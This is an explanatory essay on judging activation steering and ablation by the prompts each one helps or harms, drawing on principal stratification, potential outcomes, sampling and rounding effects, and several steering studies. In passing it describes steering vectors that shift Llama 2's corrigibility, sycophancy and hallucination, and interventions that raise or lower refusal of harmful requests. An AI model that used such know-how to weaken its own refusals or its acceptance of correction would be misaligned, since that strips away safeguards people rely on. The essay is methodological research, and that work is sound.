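# Principal stratification and the evaluation of activation steering: who is helped, who is harmed, and what averages hide

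## Steering, ablation and the two outcomes of one prompt

Activation steering is a method for changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. Ablation is a related method that removes part of the computation. Researchers usually judge both by an average over a set of test prompts, such as the share of questions that the model answers in the intended way. A rise in that average doesn't show which prompts improved or whether any got worse.

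Statisticians have long asked this about drugs and social programmes, since a treatment that helps on average can still harm some people. Principal stratification is one of the tools they built to study such uneven responses. It groups the units of a study by the values that an intermediate variable, such as whether a patient takes the prescribed pills, would have with and without the treatment. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) credits the framework to Frangakis and Rubin, who published it in 2002.

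Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, show how much an average can leave out. They steered language models that work as agents, at the point where the model must choose between calling an external tool, asking the user to clarify, answering directly and declining. A classifier read the model's activations and switched the steering on only where it detected a likely error. On a test set of 548 decisions, steering Qwen2.5-7B corrected 92 wrong decisions and made 13 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 79. For Phi-3.5-mini the net gain was 55. There the classifier also fired on 93 decisions that were already correct, and steering made 52 of them wrong, so it must have corrected 107 others. Steering therefore corrected more decisions in Phi-3.5-mini than in Qwen2.5-7B, but it also made four times as many correct ones wrong.

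### How a steering vector works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the step as

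$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention step but before the MLP. The attention module mostly moves information between tokens; the MLP transforms each token's numbers separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Since each layer works by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add something as well, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

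An early version of the method, Activation Addition, needs only two contrasting prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes the procedure: the researcher runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, rescales the difference and adds it at a chosen layer of a new run. The resulting vector also reflects any other differences between the two prompts. To reduce this noise, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Their method, usually shortened to CAA, has become a common reference point for later work.

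Take corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction or modification. One question in their data proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether it consents: answer A consents, answer B refuses. The researchers run the model on the question with "A" appended and again with "B" appended, and record the activations at the answer letter. The two texts differ by a single letter, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels much of what is peculiar to the question. Averaging the differences gives the steering vector:

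$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, $p$ a question, $c_+$ the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_-$ the answer that shows its opposite, and $a_L$ the activations at layer $L$. To steer, the researcher replaces the state $h_L$ at that layer with

$$\tilde h_L = h_L + \alpha v.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. Large multipliers made the model's free text worse, so the researchers used a limited range.

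For each behaviour, they reported the average probability, over 50 test questions, that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a multiplier of 1 raised this average from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility and from 0.54 to 0.78 for hallucination. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the facts, adding the vector lowered the average slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Subtracting the vector also lowered the average, to 0.56. The change of 0.03 could mean that little happened on any question, or that large rises on some questions nearly cancelled large falls on others.

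In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of CAA on each prompt, using 40 datasets and two models. They measured the change in the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. Effects varied widely within datasets, and in several datasets steering shifted almost half of the prompts against the intended direction. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 36 datasets on the smaller Llama 2 model. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, and every type had a positive effect on average. Yet about a third of test prompts shifted the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Many of these shifts in logit difference will be too small to change the answer. There is no reason to expect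 a uniform effect, because the same vector is added to a different internal state for each prompt and the later layers are nonlinear.

In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, or deletes one direction from the activations, then runs the rest of the model as usual. If the behaviour changes, the component or direction contributed to it under those test conditions, though the result can depend on the replacement chosen.

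### Potential outcomes and their average

The notation for comparing a treated with an untreated unit comes from statistics. Let $Z$ be 1 when the intervention is on and 0 when it is off, and let $Y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each prompt $i$ then has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(0)$, its result without the intervention, and $Y_i(1)$, its result with it. The effect on that prompt is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all $n$ prompts:

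$$\mathrm{ATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big].$$

The prompts in the following table are invented. Suppose someone steers a model away from sycophancy, and $Y$ records whether its answer is factually right.

| Prompt | $Y(0)$ | $Y(1)$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| User is sure that 7 × 8 is 54 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
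| User argues that whales are fish | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| User says, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| User asks how many days a leap year has | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User gives a wrong date for an obscure treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **2/6** | **4/6** | **+2/6** |

Accuracy doubles, and the average treatment effect is one third. Three prompts improved and one got worse, since steering against agreement with users also affects prompts where the user is right. If steering had corrected the answers to two prompts and left the other four unchanged, every figure in the bottom row would be the same. A prompt's response type is its pair of outcomes, and the bottom row does not determine how many prompts of each type there are.

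Such a table has a definite meaning only if $Z = 1$ stands for one specific intervention, with a fixed vector, layer and multiplier. Tan and colleagues ran their prompts at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, so each prompt has seven potential outcomes, and weak steering may help a prompt that strong steering harms. Statisticians also require that treating one unit not affect the outcomes of the others. Vaccine trials can break this rule, because a vaccinated person also protects the neighbours. Prompts satisfy it as long as the model's weights stay fixed and each prompt starts a new conversation.

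### Why a model can show both outcomes

For patients, half of the outcome entries in such a table would be missing. If a patient takes a drug, we observe $Y(1)$ but cannot observe what $Y(0)$ would have been. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in a 1986 article. A randomised trial can estimate the average treatment effect, but not the individual effects. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect.

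Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise in their experiments, because they could run the model on the same input under any intervention they chose. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Since both ratios are known for the same sentence, the effect of the change on that sentence can be calculated directly.

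Steering experiments can use the same design. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a vector at layer 40 while the model answered each test prompt, and varied the multiplier. The model always chose the highest-scoring next token (greedy decoding), which involves no chance, so any difference between two outputs for the same prompt could be attributed to the multiplier. The paper used the run with a multiplier of zero as a control, because the steered copy of the model might have drifted from the system that produced the original responses.

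Comparing a prompt's answers with and without steering is less reliable when the model samples its tokens at random, as chat systems commonly do. The same prompt can then produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next with no intervention, so a difference between two sampled answers may be due to chance. Vig and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing probabilities, which the prompt and the weights determine exactly.

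### The causal language that interpretability already uses

Interpretability researchers have borrowed from causal inference for years, chiefly from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Vig and colleagues give the example of a drug that acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is the mediator in this example, and single neurons and attention heads are the mediators in their analysis of models. The total effect is the change in the output when the input changes. To measure the direct effect, they change the input but hold the mediator at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the original input but give the mediator the value it would have had under the changed input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024)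 reviews the whole field of interpretability in terms of mediation.

Another framework, causal abstraction, compares a network's computation with a simpler causal model of the same task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes steering in this framework but warns that steering can push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. For this reason, the steered outcomes in the column $Y(1)$, which are facts about the edited model, may reveal little about how the unedited model arrives at its answers.

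The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) applies these levels to models' refusal of harmful requests. At the level of association, a researcher observes that certain activations in a layer predict refusal. This shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but the model may or may not use the information. At the level of intervention, the researcher changes the activations and finds that refusals become more or less frequent across the tested prompts. A counterfactual question is about a single prompt. If the model complied with a harmful request, what change in the activations would have made it refuse?

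Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one, but researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods supported. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

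The average treatment effect of steering is an interventional quantity. Which prompts got worse is a counterfactual question, because answering it requires both outcomes of the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable at present, since a researcher must first specify what stays fixed when the intervention changes. This conflicts with Vig and colleagues less than it seems to, because in a greedy run the prompt, the weights and the intervention together determine the output, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Running the same prompt again with only the intervention changed therefore gives the counterfactual outcome. With sampling, the output also depends on random draws, so the researcher must decide whether the steered run reuses the draws from the unsteered one.

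The caution of Joshi and colleagues applies more strongly to claims about mechanism. When refusals rise and fall with the multiplier, the vector can be used to control refusal, but this does not show that the model contains a variable for refusal that corresponds to the vector. The vector may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the unsteered model never takes. A table of potential outcomes does not assume that such a variable exists, because it records only what the model produced for each prompt with and without the vector.

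Principal strata would sort prompts by how they respond, which neither mediation nor Pearl's levels do. Mediation divides an effect among the pathways inside a model, and Pearl's levels classify questions by the evidence they require. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied principal strata to steering or ablation.

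## Helped, harmed and unaffected prompts

If every outcome counts as either a success or a failure, a prompt can respond to steering in only four ways.

| Response type | $Y(0)$ | $Y(1)$ | Effect | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0 | 1 | +1 | $p_{\text{helped}}$ |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | −1 | $p_{\text{harmed}}$ |
| Always succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 | $p_{\text{always}}$ |
| Never succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p_{\text{never}}$ |

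Each prompt belongs to exactly one type, so the four shares add up to 1. With steering on, the successes are the helped prompts and the prompts that always succeed. With steering off, they are the harmed prompts and the prompts that always succeed. The average treatment effect is the difference between these two success rates, and the prompts that always succeed cancel out:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = (p_{\text{helped}} + p_{\text{always}}) - (p_{\text{harmed}} + p_{\text{always}}) = p_{\text{helped}} - p_{\text{harmed}}.$$

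The average effect therefore determines the difference between the helped and harmed shares, but not the size of either. Suppose a model answers 50% of prompts correctly without steering and 55% with it. Steering may have helped 35% of the prompts and harmed 30%, while 20% succeed either way and 15% fail either way. Or it may have helped 5% and harmed none, while 50% succeed either way and 45% fail either way. The average effect is 5 points in both cases, but steering changed the outcome of 65% of the prompts in the first and 5% in the second.

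This matters most when a new error does more harm than a correction does good. If a developer counts each harmed prompt twice, the vector that helps 35% and harms 30% scores −25 points, while the vector that helps 5% and harms none scores +5. But a developer who could apply the first vector only to the prompts it helps would gain 35 points, compared with at most 5 from the second.

Real data from Li and Li's tool-calling agents show a similar contrast. Steering helped a larger share of decisions in Phi-3.5-mini than in Qwen2.5-7B, but it also harmed a larger share, so its average effect was 10 points in Phi-3.5-mini and 14.4 in Qwen2.5-7B.

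### What counts as harm

In the table above, a harmed prompt is one whose answer changed from right to wrong. Researchers also call it harm when steering weakens the model's preference for the intended answer, whether or not the answer changes, and when it damages a behaviour nobody meant to change. These kinds of harm can occur separately, and most published figures concern the model's preference.

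Written as a formula, the logit difference that Tan and colleagues used to measure this preference is

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the intended behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. Under greedy decoding the model gives the intended answer when $m$ is above zero. A prompt is anti-steerable if steering moves $m$ down instead of up. The following cases are invented, and the probabilities compare only the two answer options.

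| $m$ unsteered | $m$ steered | Probability of intended answer | Anti-steerable? | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 98% → 95% | Yes | Always succeeds |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 62% → 38% | Yes | Harmed |
| −1.0 | −3.0 | 27% → 5% | Yes | Never succeeds |
| −3.0 | −1.0 | 5% → 27% | No | Never succeeds |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 38% → 62% | No | Helped |

Three of the five prompts are anti-steerable, but the answer changed on only one of them. With two options, a right answer becomes wrong only if $m$ falls from above zero to below it, so every harmed prompt is anti-steerable. The harmed share at a given multiplier therefore cannot exceed the anti-steerable share, and may be far below it. This argument assumes greedy decoding.

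Measuring damage to another behaviour requires a separate outcome variable. A vector against sycophancy may improve a model's answers to opinionated users and worsen its arithmetic, so the prompts must be sorted into the four types separately for each outcome. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), reviews the evidence on such side effects. Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors, at multipliers of 1 and −1, lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. But a two-point fall is the harmed share minus the helped share, so steering could have spoiled 2% of the answers and corrected none, or spoiled 12% and corrected 10%.

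### How often steering moves a prompt the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how the effect of steering varies from one prompt to the next. Most of their datasets came from a collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each of over 100 behaviours and personas. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each prompt they measured $m$ at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. They called the slope the prompt's steerability, and a prompt with a negative slope, which steering moved the wrong way, anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable.

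This slope does not compare a steered run with an unsteered one. Because the seven multipliers $\lambda$ lie symmetrically around zero, the least-squares slope reduces to

$$s = \frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda),$$

and the unsteered run, with $\lambda = 0$, drops out of the sum. The slope compares adding the vector with subtracting it. A prompt can have a positive slope even though its $m$ is lower at a multiplier of 1 than with no steering at all. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy results had this shape on average: adding the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, but subtracting it lowered the probability further, so a line through the three points rises. The share of negative slopes can therefore differ from the share of prompts that steering at a fixed strength moves the wrong way.

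Braun and colleagues measured that second share directly. For each prompt, they subtracted the unsteered $m$ from the $m$ at a multiplier of 1, then counted the negative results. They took their datasets from the same collection, with 250 training examples for each vector and 500 test prompts. The share was about a third overall and ranged from 29% to 43% depending on the type of prompt they used to build the vector. These logit differences contradict monotonicity, an assumption often used in causal inference that a treatment never pushes any unit the wrong way. By the ceiling derived above, steering turned at most about a third of the answers from the intended option to the other one, and possibly far fewer.

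The answer labels are part of the explanation. In all of the datasets the intended answer can be labelled either "A" or "B", and in some the options are "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues balanced these possibilities when they built their vectors, so that no vector would simply represent a letter. The slope still often depended heavily on the intended answer's label. One dataset on corrigibility was easier to steer when the intended answer was B, and one on whether the model identifies itself as a language model was easier to steer when it was A.

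Such a bias could make half of a dataset anti-steerable. In the extreme case, a vector would only raise the logit of "Yes". In a balanced dataset, "Yes" is the intended answer to half of the questions, so the vector would move half of the prompts the right way and half the wrong way, and the average effect would be close to zero. Tan and colleagues found datasets whose slopes formed two clusters, sometimes with one cluster below zero. The usual correction for a model's bias towards one letter doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts the bias present before steering but not the response to steering. Answer position and token accounted for a large part of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

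### Training examples that disagree

Braun's thesis treats the label bias as one case of a more general problem, which is visible in the training data before steering. A CAA vector $v$ is the mean of the activation differences $\Delta_i$ from the training pairs. This mean represents the differences fairly well if they point in similar directions, but may represent few of them if their directions vary widely. To measure how closely the directions agree, Braun averaged the cosine similarity between each $\Delta_i$ and $v$ over the training set. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

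A second measure asks how clearly the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction. Braun projected all of them onto the line through the two group means and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

the distance between the group means in units of the typical spread within a group. Across the 36 datasets, higher directional agreement and higher $d'$ both went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

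Disagreement among the individual differences also shortens the steering vector, which is their mean. Two differences of equal length that point in opposite directions average to zero, and partial disagreement shortens the mean less. Braun divided the length of each individual difference by the length of the steering vector. This ratio was typically about 2 in the datasets that were easiest to steer. In the hardest ones it averaged more than 4, although the individual differences were of broadly similar length, because much of what the training pairs contained had cancelled out.

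These measures describe whole datasets, so a researcher can use them to predict that steering a certain behaviour will be unreliable, but not to identify the prompts that will move the wrong way. Some prompts do so even when the geometry is good. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts were anti-steerable. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlational. A clean linear representation of a behaviour inside the model might produce both the tidy training data and the reliable steering.

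### Counting the answers that changed

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) counted changed answers instead of shifts in logits. The researchers built an arithmetic task called ChainSearch from the numbers puzzle on the television show *Countdown*, in which the player combines some or all of six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. They trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters to write out its search step by step, backtrack from dead ends, and finish with an expression. The model solved 71% of the test problems, so steering could both spoil right answers and correct wrong ones.

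They wanted to know whether the model's activations contain a direction for heading towards a correct answer, and whether steering along it would improve the answers. They built vectors in three ways. The first used the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the final answer will be right. The second, a form of CAA, subtracted the average activations of failed solutions from those of successful ones. The third, direct optimisation, adjusted the vector to make correct final answers as likely as possible.

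Nwadike and colleagues then ran each test problem with and without steering. They counted a problem as improved if a wrong final answer became right and as worsened if a right one became wrong. These are the helped and harmed types. The table shows results on 256 problems when they steered attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. For CAA and direct optimisation, it shows results for the settings that improved the most problems.

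| Vector | Improved | Worsened | Total changed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 5 | 4 | 9 | +0.4 points |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | 8 | +0.8 points |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | 10 | −1.6 points |

Steering changed between 3% and 4% of the outcomes, some for the better and some for the worse, and these changes mostly cancel out in the averages. With counts this small, none of the three averages is clearly different from zero.

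In another experiment, on 512 problems, the researchers varied how often they steered. They steered only before the first arithmetic step, before every arithmetic step, or both before every arithmetic step and after each new or restored set of numbers. More frequent steering changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

The model's starting accuracy suggests one reason. Let $r$ be the chance that steering spoils a right answer and $w$ the chance that it corrects a wrong one. With 71% of answers right to begin with, the average effect is

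$$0.29\,w - 0.71\,r,$$

so steering must correct wrong answers at about 2.4 times the rate at which it spoils right ones just to break even. In the CAA row of the table, if the 256 problems had the usual accuracy, steering corrected about 7% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 2% of the right ones, which comes out just above zero. A vector that merely disturbs the computation is unlikely to do even that well. One bad step can ruin a correct solution, whereas most changes to a wrong solution leave it wrong. If each further intervention adds to the disturbance, the worsened problems will outnumber the improved ones by more and more.

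Other results from Nwadike and colleagues also look more like disturbance than a push towards correct reasoning. If a vector pointed from wrong to right reasoning, reversing it should turn a benefit into a loss. When the researchers reversed the CAA vectors on 512 problems, neither the original nor the reversed vectors did consistently better. Steering also changed the length of the solutions, how often the model backtracked, and whether the final expression was well formed, but these changes followed no common pattern.

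### Is the question format or the vector to blame?

Anti-steerable prompts may be a by-product of multiple-choice tests, and the label bias could be a sign of this. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues cannot rule it out, because they tested only questions with two fixed answers. Tan and colleagues defend the format by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally correlated with results from open-ended text. Such a correlation would show that behaviours that are easy to steer in one format tend to be easy to steer in the other, but the prompts that move the wrong way could still differ between formats.

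In ChainSearch, the model writes its whole solution freely instead of choosing an answer letter, and steering still improved some answers and worsened others. Opposite effects are therefore not confined to multiple choice. But the experiment used a very small model and a single puzzle, and none of its vectors reliably helped, so we cannot infer from it how often a vector that works well on average would harm individual prompts when a large chat model writes ordinary text. Li and Li's agents are closer to that case because steering gave them a clear net gain and still harmed some decisions, but their outcome was a choice among four fixed actions.

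A sceptic might instead blame the vectors. The studies tested several faults that a vector could have:

- **Wrong layer.** Tan and colleagues repeated their search for the best layer on the datasets that had steered worst. For almost all of them the best layer was the one they had already used.
- **Wrong strength.** They also recalculated the slopes over different ranges of multipliers, and the overall pattern stayed the same.
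- **Too few examples.** Braun compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, and the main experiments used 250.
- **Weak training prompts.** Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, to bring out the behaviour more strongly, did not make the vectors in Braun and colleagues' experiments clearly more reliable.
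- **Wrong objective.** CAA only subtracts averages and never checks whether the result improves the output. Direct optimisation does, and Nwadike and colleagues still found worsened answers. Their training objective scored the final answer after the model's original, unsteered reasoning, however, while in the test the model wrote new reasoning under steering.

The ChainSearch model did contain information about whether its answer would be right. By the end of a solution, Nwadike and colleagues' probes ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. Evidently, steering along a direction that predicts whether an answer will be right does not always produce a right answer.

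The remaining possibility is that no single fixed vector suits every prompt. Braun favours this explanation and suggests that behaviours which are hard to steer need a more flexible intervention than adding the same numbers to every activation. If so, the sceptic may be right about the vectors, but a more careful estimate of the same average would not help. All three groups added fixed vectors, so we cannot tell from their results whether a flexible method would harm fewer prompts.

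Braun also compared vectors built from different types of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. The agreement was much weaker on individual prompts, and for some pairs of types the correlation was negative. An "anti-steerable" prompt, which one vector moves the wrong way, may respond well to another vector for the same behaviour, so its response type depends on the vector as well as the prompt.

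## Greedy decoding, sampling and what can be known about a single response

A prompt's response type also depends on how the model turns its scores into text. Under greedy decoding, if the output is the same every time, running the prompt once without steering and once with it reveals the response type. When the model samples its tokens, two runs are not enough to determine whether steering did harm.

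### Greedy runs that do not repeat

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero. In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee repeatable text. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, even commercial model APIs are not deterministic at this setting.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is how many prompts it processes together. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

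Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one of their examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. With a common 16-bit number format, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

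Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batch size. They ran each text through a small Qwen model twice alone, then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs gave identical next-token choices. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%), all where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Even this low rate can affect many long answers, because each contains many tokens. Before they retrained the model to reduce the problem, 53.8% of its solutions to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between batch sizes of 1 and 32.

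A steering experiment therefore needs the same hardware, number format and batch size for the steered and unsteered runs. Otherwise rounding may spoil an answer and the researcher will attribute the error to the vector. This mistake is especially likely with weak steering, which changes answers mainly where two tokens nearly tie, as rounding does. Repeating the unsteered run, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did, is a simple check, because any changes between the repeats cannot be due to steering. The check holds only for the settings it used. Batching did not change their model's answers at a text length of 512 tokens, but it did at 384 tokens with batches of 8 or 16.

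### Success rates do not determine harm

Suppose the model samples its answers, and a researcher runs one prompt thousands of times with steering and thousands of times without. The results show the prompt's success rate without steering, $p_0$, and with steering, $p_1$. They do not show how often a run that succeeded without steering would have failed with it, a probability written here as $h$.

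The two success rates do put limits on $h$. A harmed run succeeds without steering, so $h$ cannot exceed $p_0$. It also fails with steering, so $h$ cannot exceed $1-p_1$. For the lower limit, note that every unsteered success either survives steering or is harmed by it. At most $p_1$ of all runs can survive, because $p_1$ is the total success rate with steering, so at least $p_0 - p_1$ must be harmed. Together,

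$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1-p_1).$$

For a prompt with $p_0 = 0.6$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, the harmed share of runs can be anything from 0 to 0.3, as the following table shows.

| | Helped | Harmed | Succeeds either way | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Independent runs | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Most possible harm | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

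In every row, 60% of runs succeed without steering and 70% succeed with it. The middle row shows what the researcher would find by pairing each unsteered run with an unrelated steered run. The probability that the unsteered run in a pair succeeds and the steered run fails is then $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$.

This 18% includes chance variation between runs, so it would be a mistake to report it as the harm that steering does. Suppose the steering vector is all zeros and the model answers a prompt correctly half of the time. Steering changes nothing, so $p_0 = p_1 = 0.5$, but independent runs would label 25% of the pairs as harmed and another 25% as helped. Any experiment that samples one answer with steering and one without will count some chance variation as harm, however many prompts it tests.

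### The prompt as a very fine covariate

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied the same gap in experiments on people, such as a website's test of a new version against its old one. The harmed share there is the share of people who would do well under the old version and badly under the new one, which Kallus calls the fraction negatively affected (FNA).

Researchers can narrow the possibilities if they know something about each person beforehand, such as age or past behaviour. Statisticians call such characteristics covariates and write them as $X$. Let $\mu_0(X)$ and $\mu_1(X)$ be the success rates, without and with the treatment, among people who share the same covariates. Kallus proved that

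$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \mu_0(X) - \mu_1(X))\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{FNA} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\mu_0(X),\; 1-\mu_1(X))\big].$$

The formula applies the limits derived above within each group and averages them over the groups. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning the data are compatible with every value between them. A larger trial or a better estimator cannot narrow them further without more informative covariates or an added assumption.

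Kallus also proved that the data determine the FNA exactly if and only if, in almost every covariate group, at least one of the two treatments gives everybody the same outcome. This rarely happens with people, because two patients of the same age and medical history still differ in many unrecorded ways.

For a language model, the prompt itself can serve as $X$. Two runs of one prompt share the same input and weights and differ only in their random draws. Greedy decoding removes those draws, so each prompt has one outcome with steering and one without. Kallus's condition then holds, and the two bounds are equal. They are also equal if the prompt fixes only one of the two outcomes. For example, if the unsteered model always answers a prompt correctly and the steered model does so 70% of the time, steering harms exactly 30% of the runs, however we pair them.

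Success rates for each prompt are informative under sampling too. Suppose that steering lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.7 on half of the prompts and raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 on the other half. The overall rate is 0.5 with or without steering, and from those figures alone, the share of runs harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The success rates for each prompt narrow that range to between 10% and 20%, so steering must have harmed some runs even though its average effect is zero.

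For a single prompt, the distance between the bounds works out as

$$\min(p_0,\; 1-p_0,\; p_1,\; 1-p_1).$$

The uncertainty is therefore small when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a prompt, either with steering or without it. It is greatest when both success rates are one half, and repeating the runs does not reduce it in that case.

### Reusing the same random draws

To say more about single runs, a researcher has to decide how the randomness of the steered run relates to that of the unsteered run. A rule for this is called a coupling. One coupling makes the two runs independent. Another gives both runs the same random draws, usually with the Gumbel-max trick.

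We normally think of sampling as a weighted lottery among tokens. The Gumbel-max trick produces exactly the same probabilities but keeps the luck separate from the model. The model first computes a score $\ell_v$ for each token $v$, which can be its logit or the logarithm of its probability. The computer then draws a random number $g_v$ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, for instance by drawing $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$. It adds the two numbers, and the token with the largest total wins:

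$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v).$$

Since the noise $g_v$ doesn't depend on the model, the researcher can reuse it when running the steered model. Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | Noise | Unsteered probability | Unsteered total | Steered probability | Steered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.20 | 60% | −0.31 | 80% | **−0.02** |
| No | 1.10 | 30% | **−0.10** | 15% | −0.80 |
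| Maybe | 0.40 | 10% | −1.90 | 5% | −2.60 |

In the unsteered run, the model produced "No" because of the noise, although "Yes" was more probable. Steering then raised the probability of "Yes" enough to reverse the result. If the vector had been all zeros, each token's total would have been the same in both runs, and the runs would have produced the same text. Under this coupling, an intervention that does nothing therefore never appears to cause harm.

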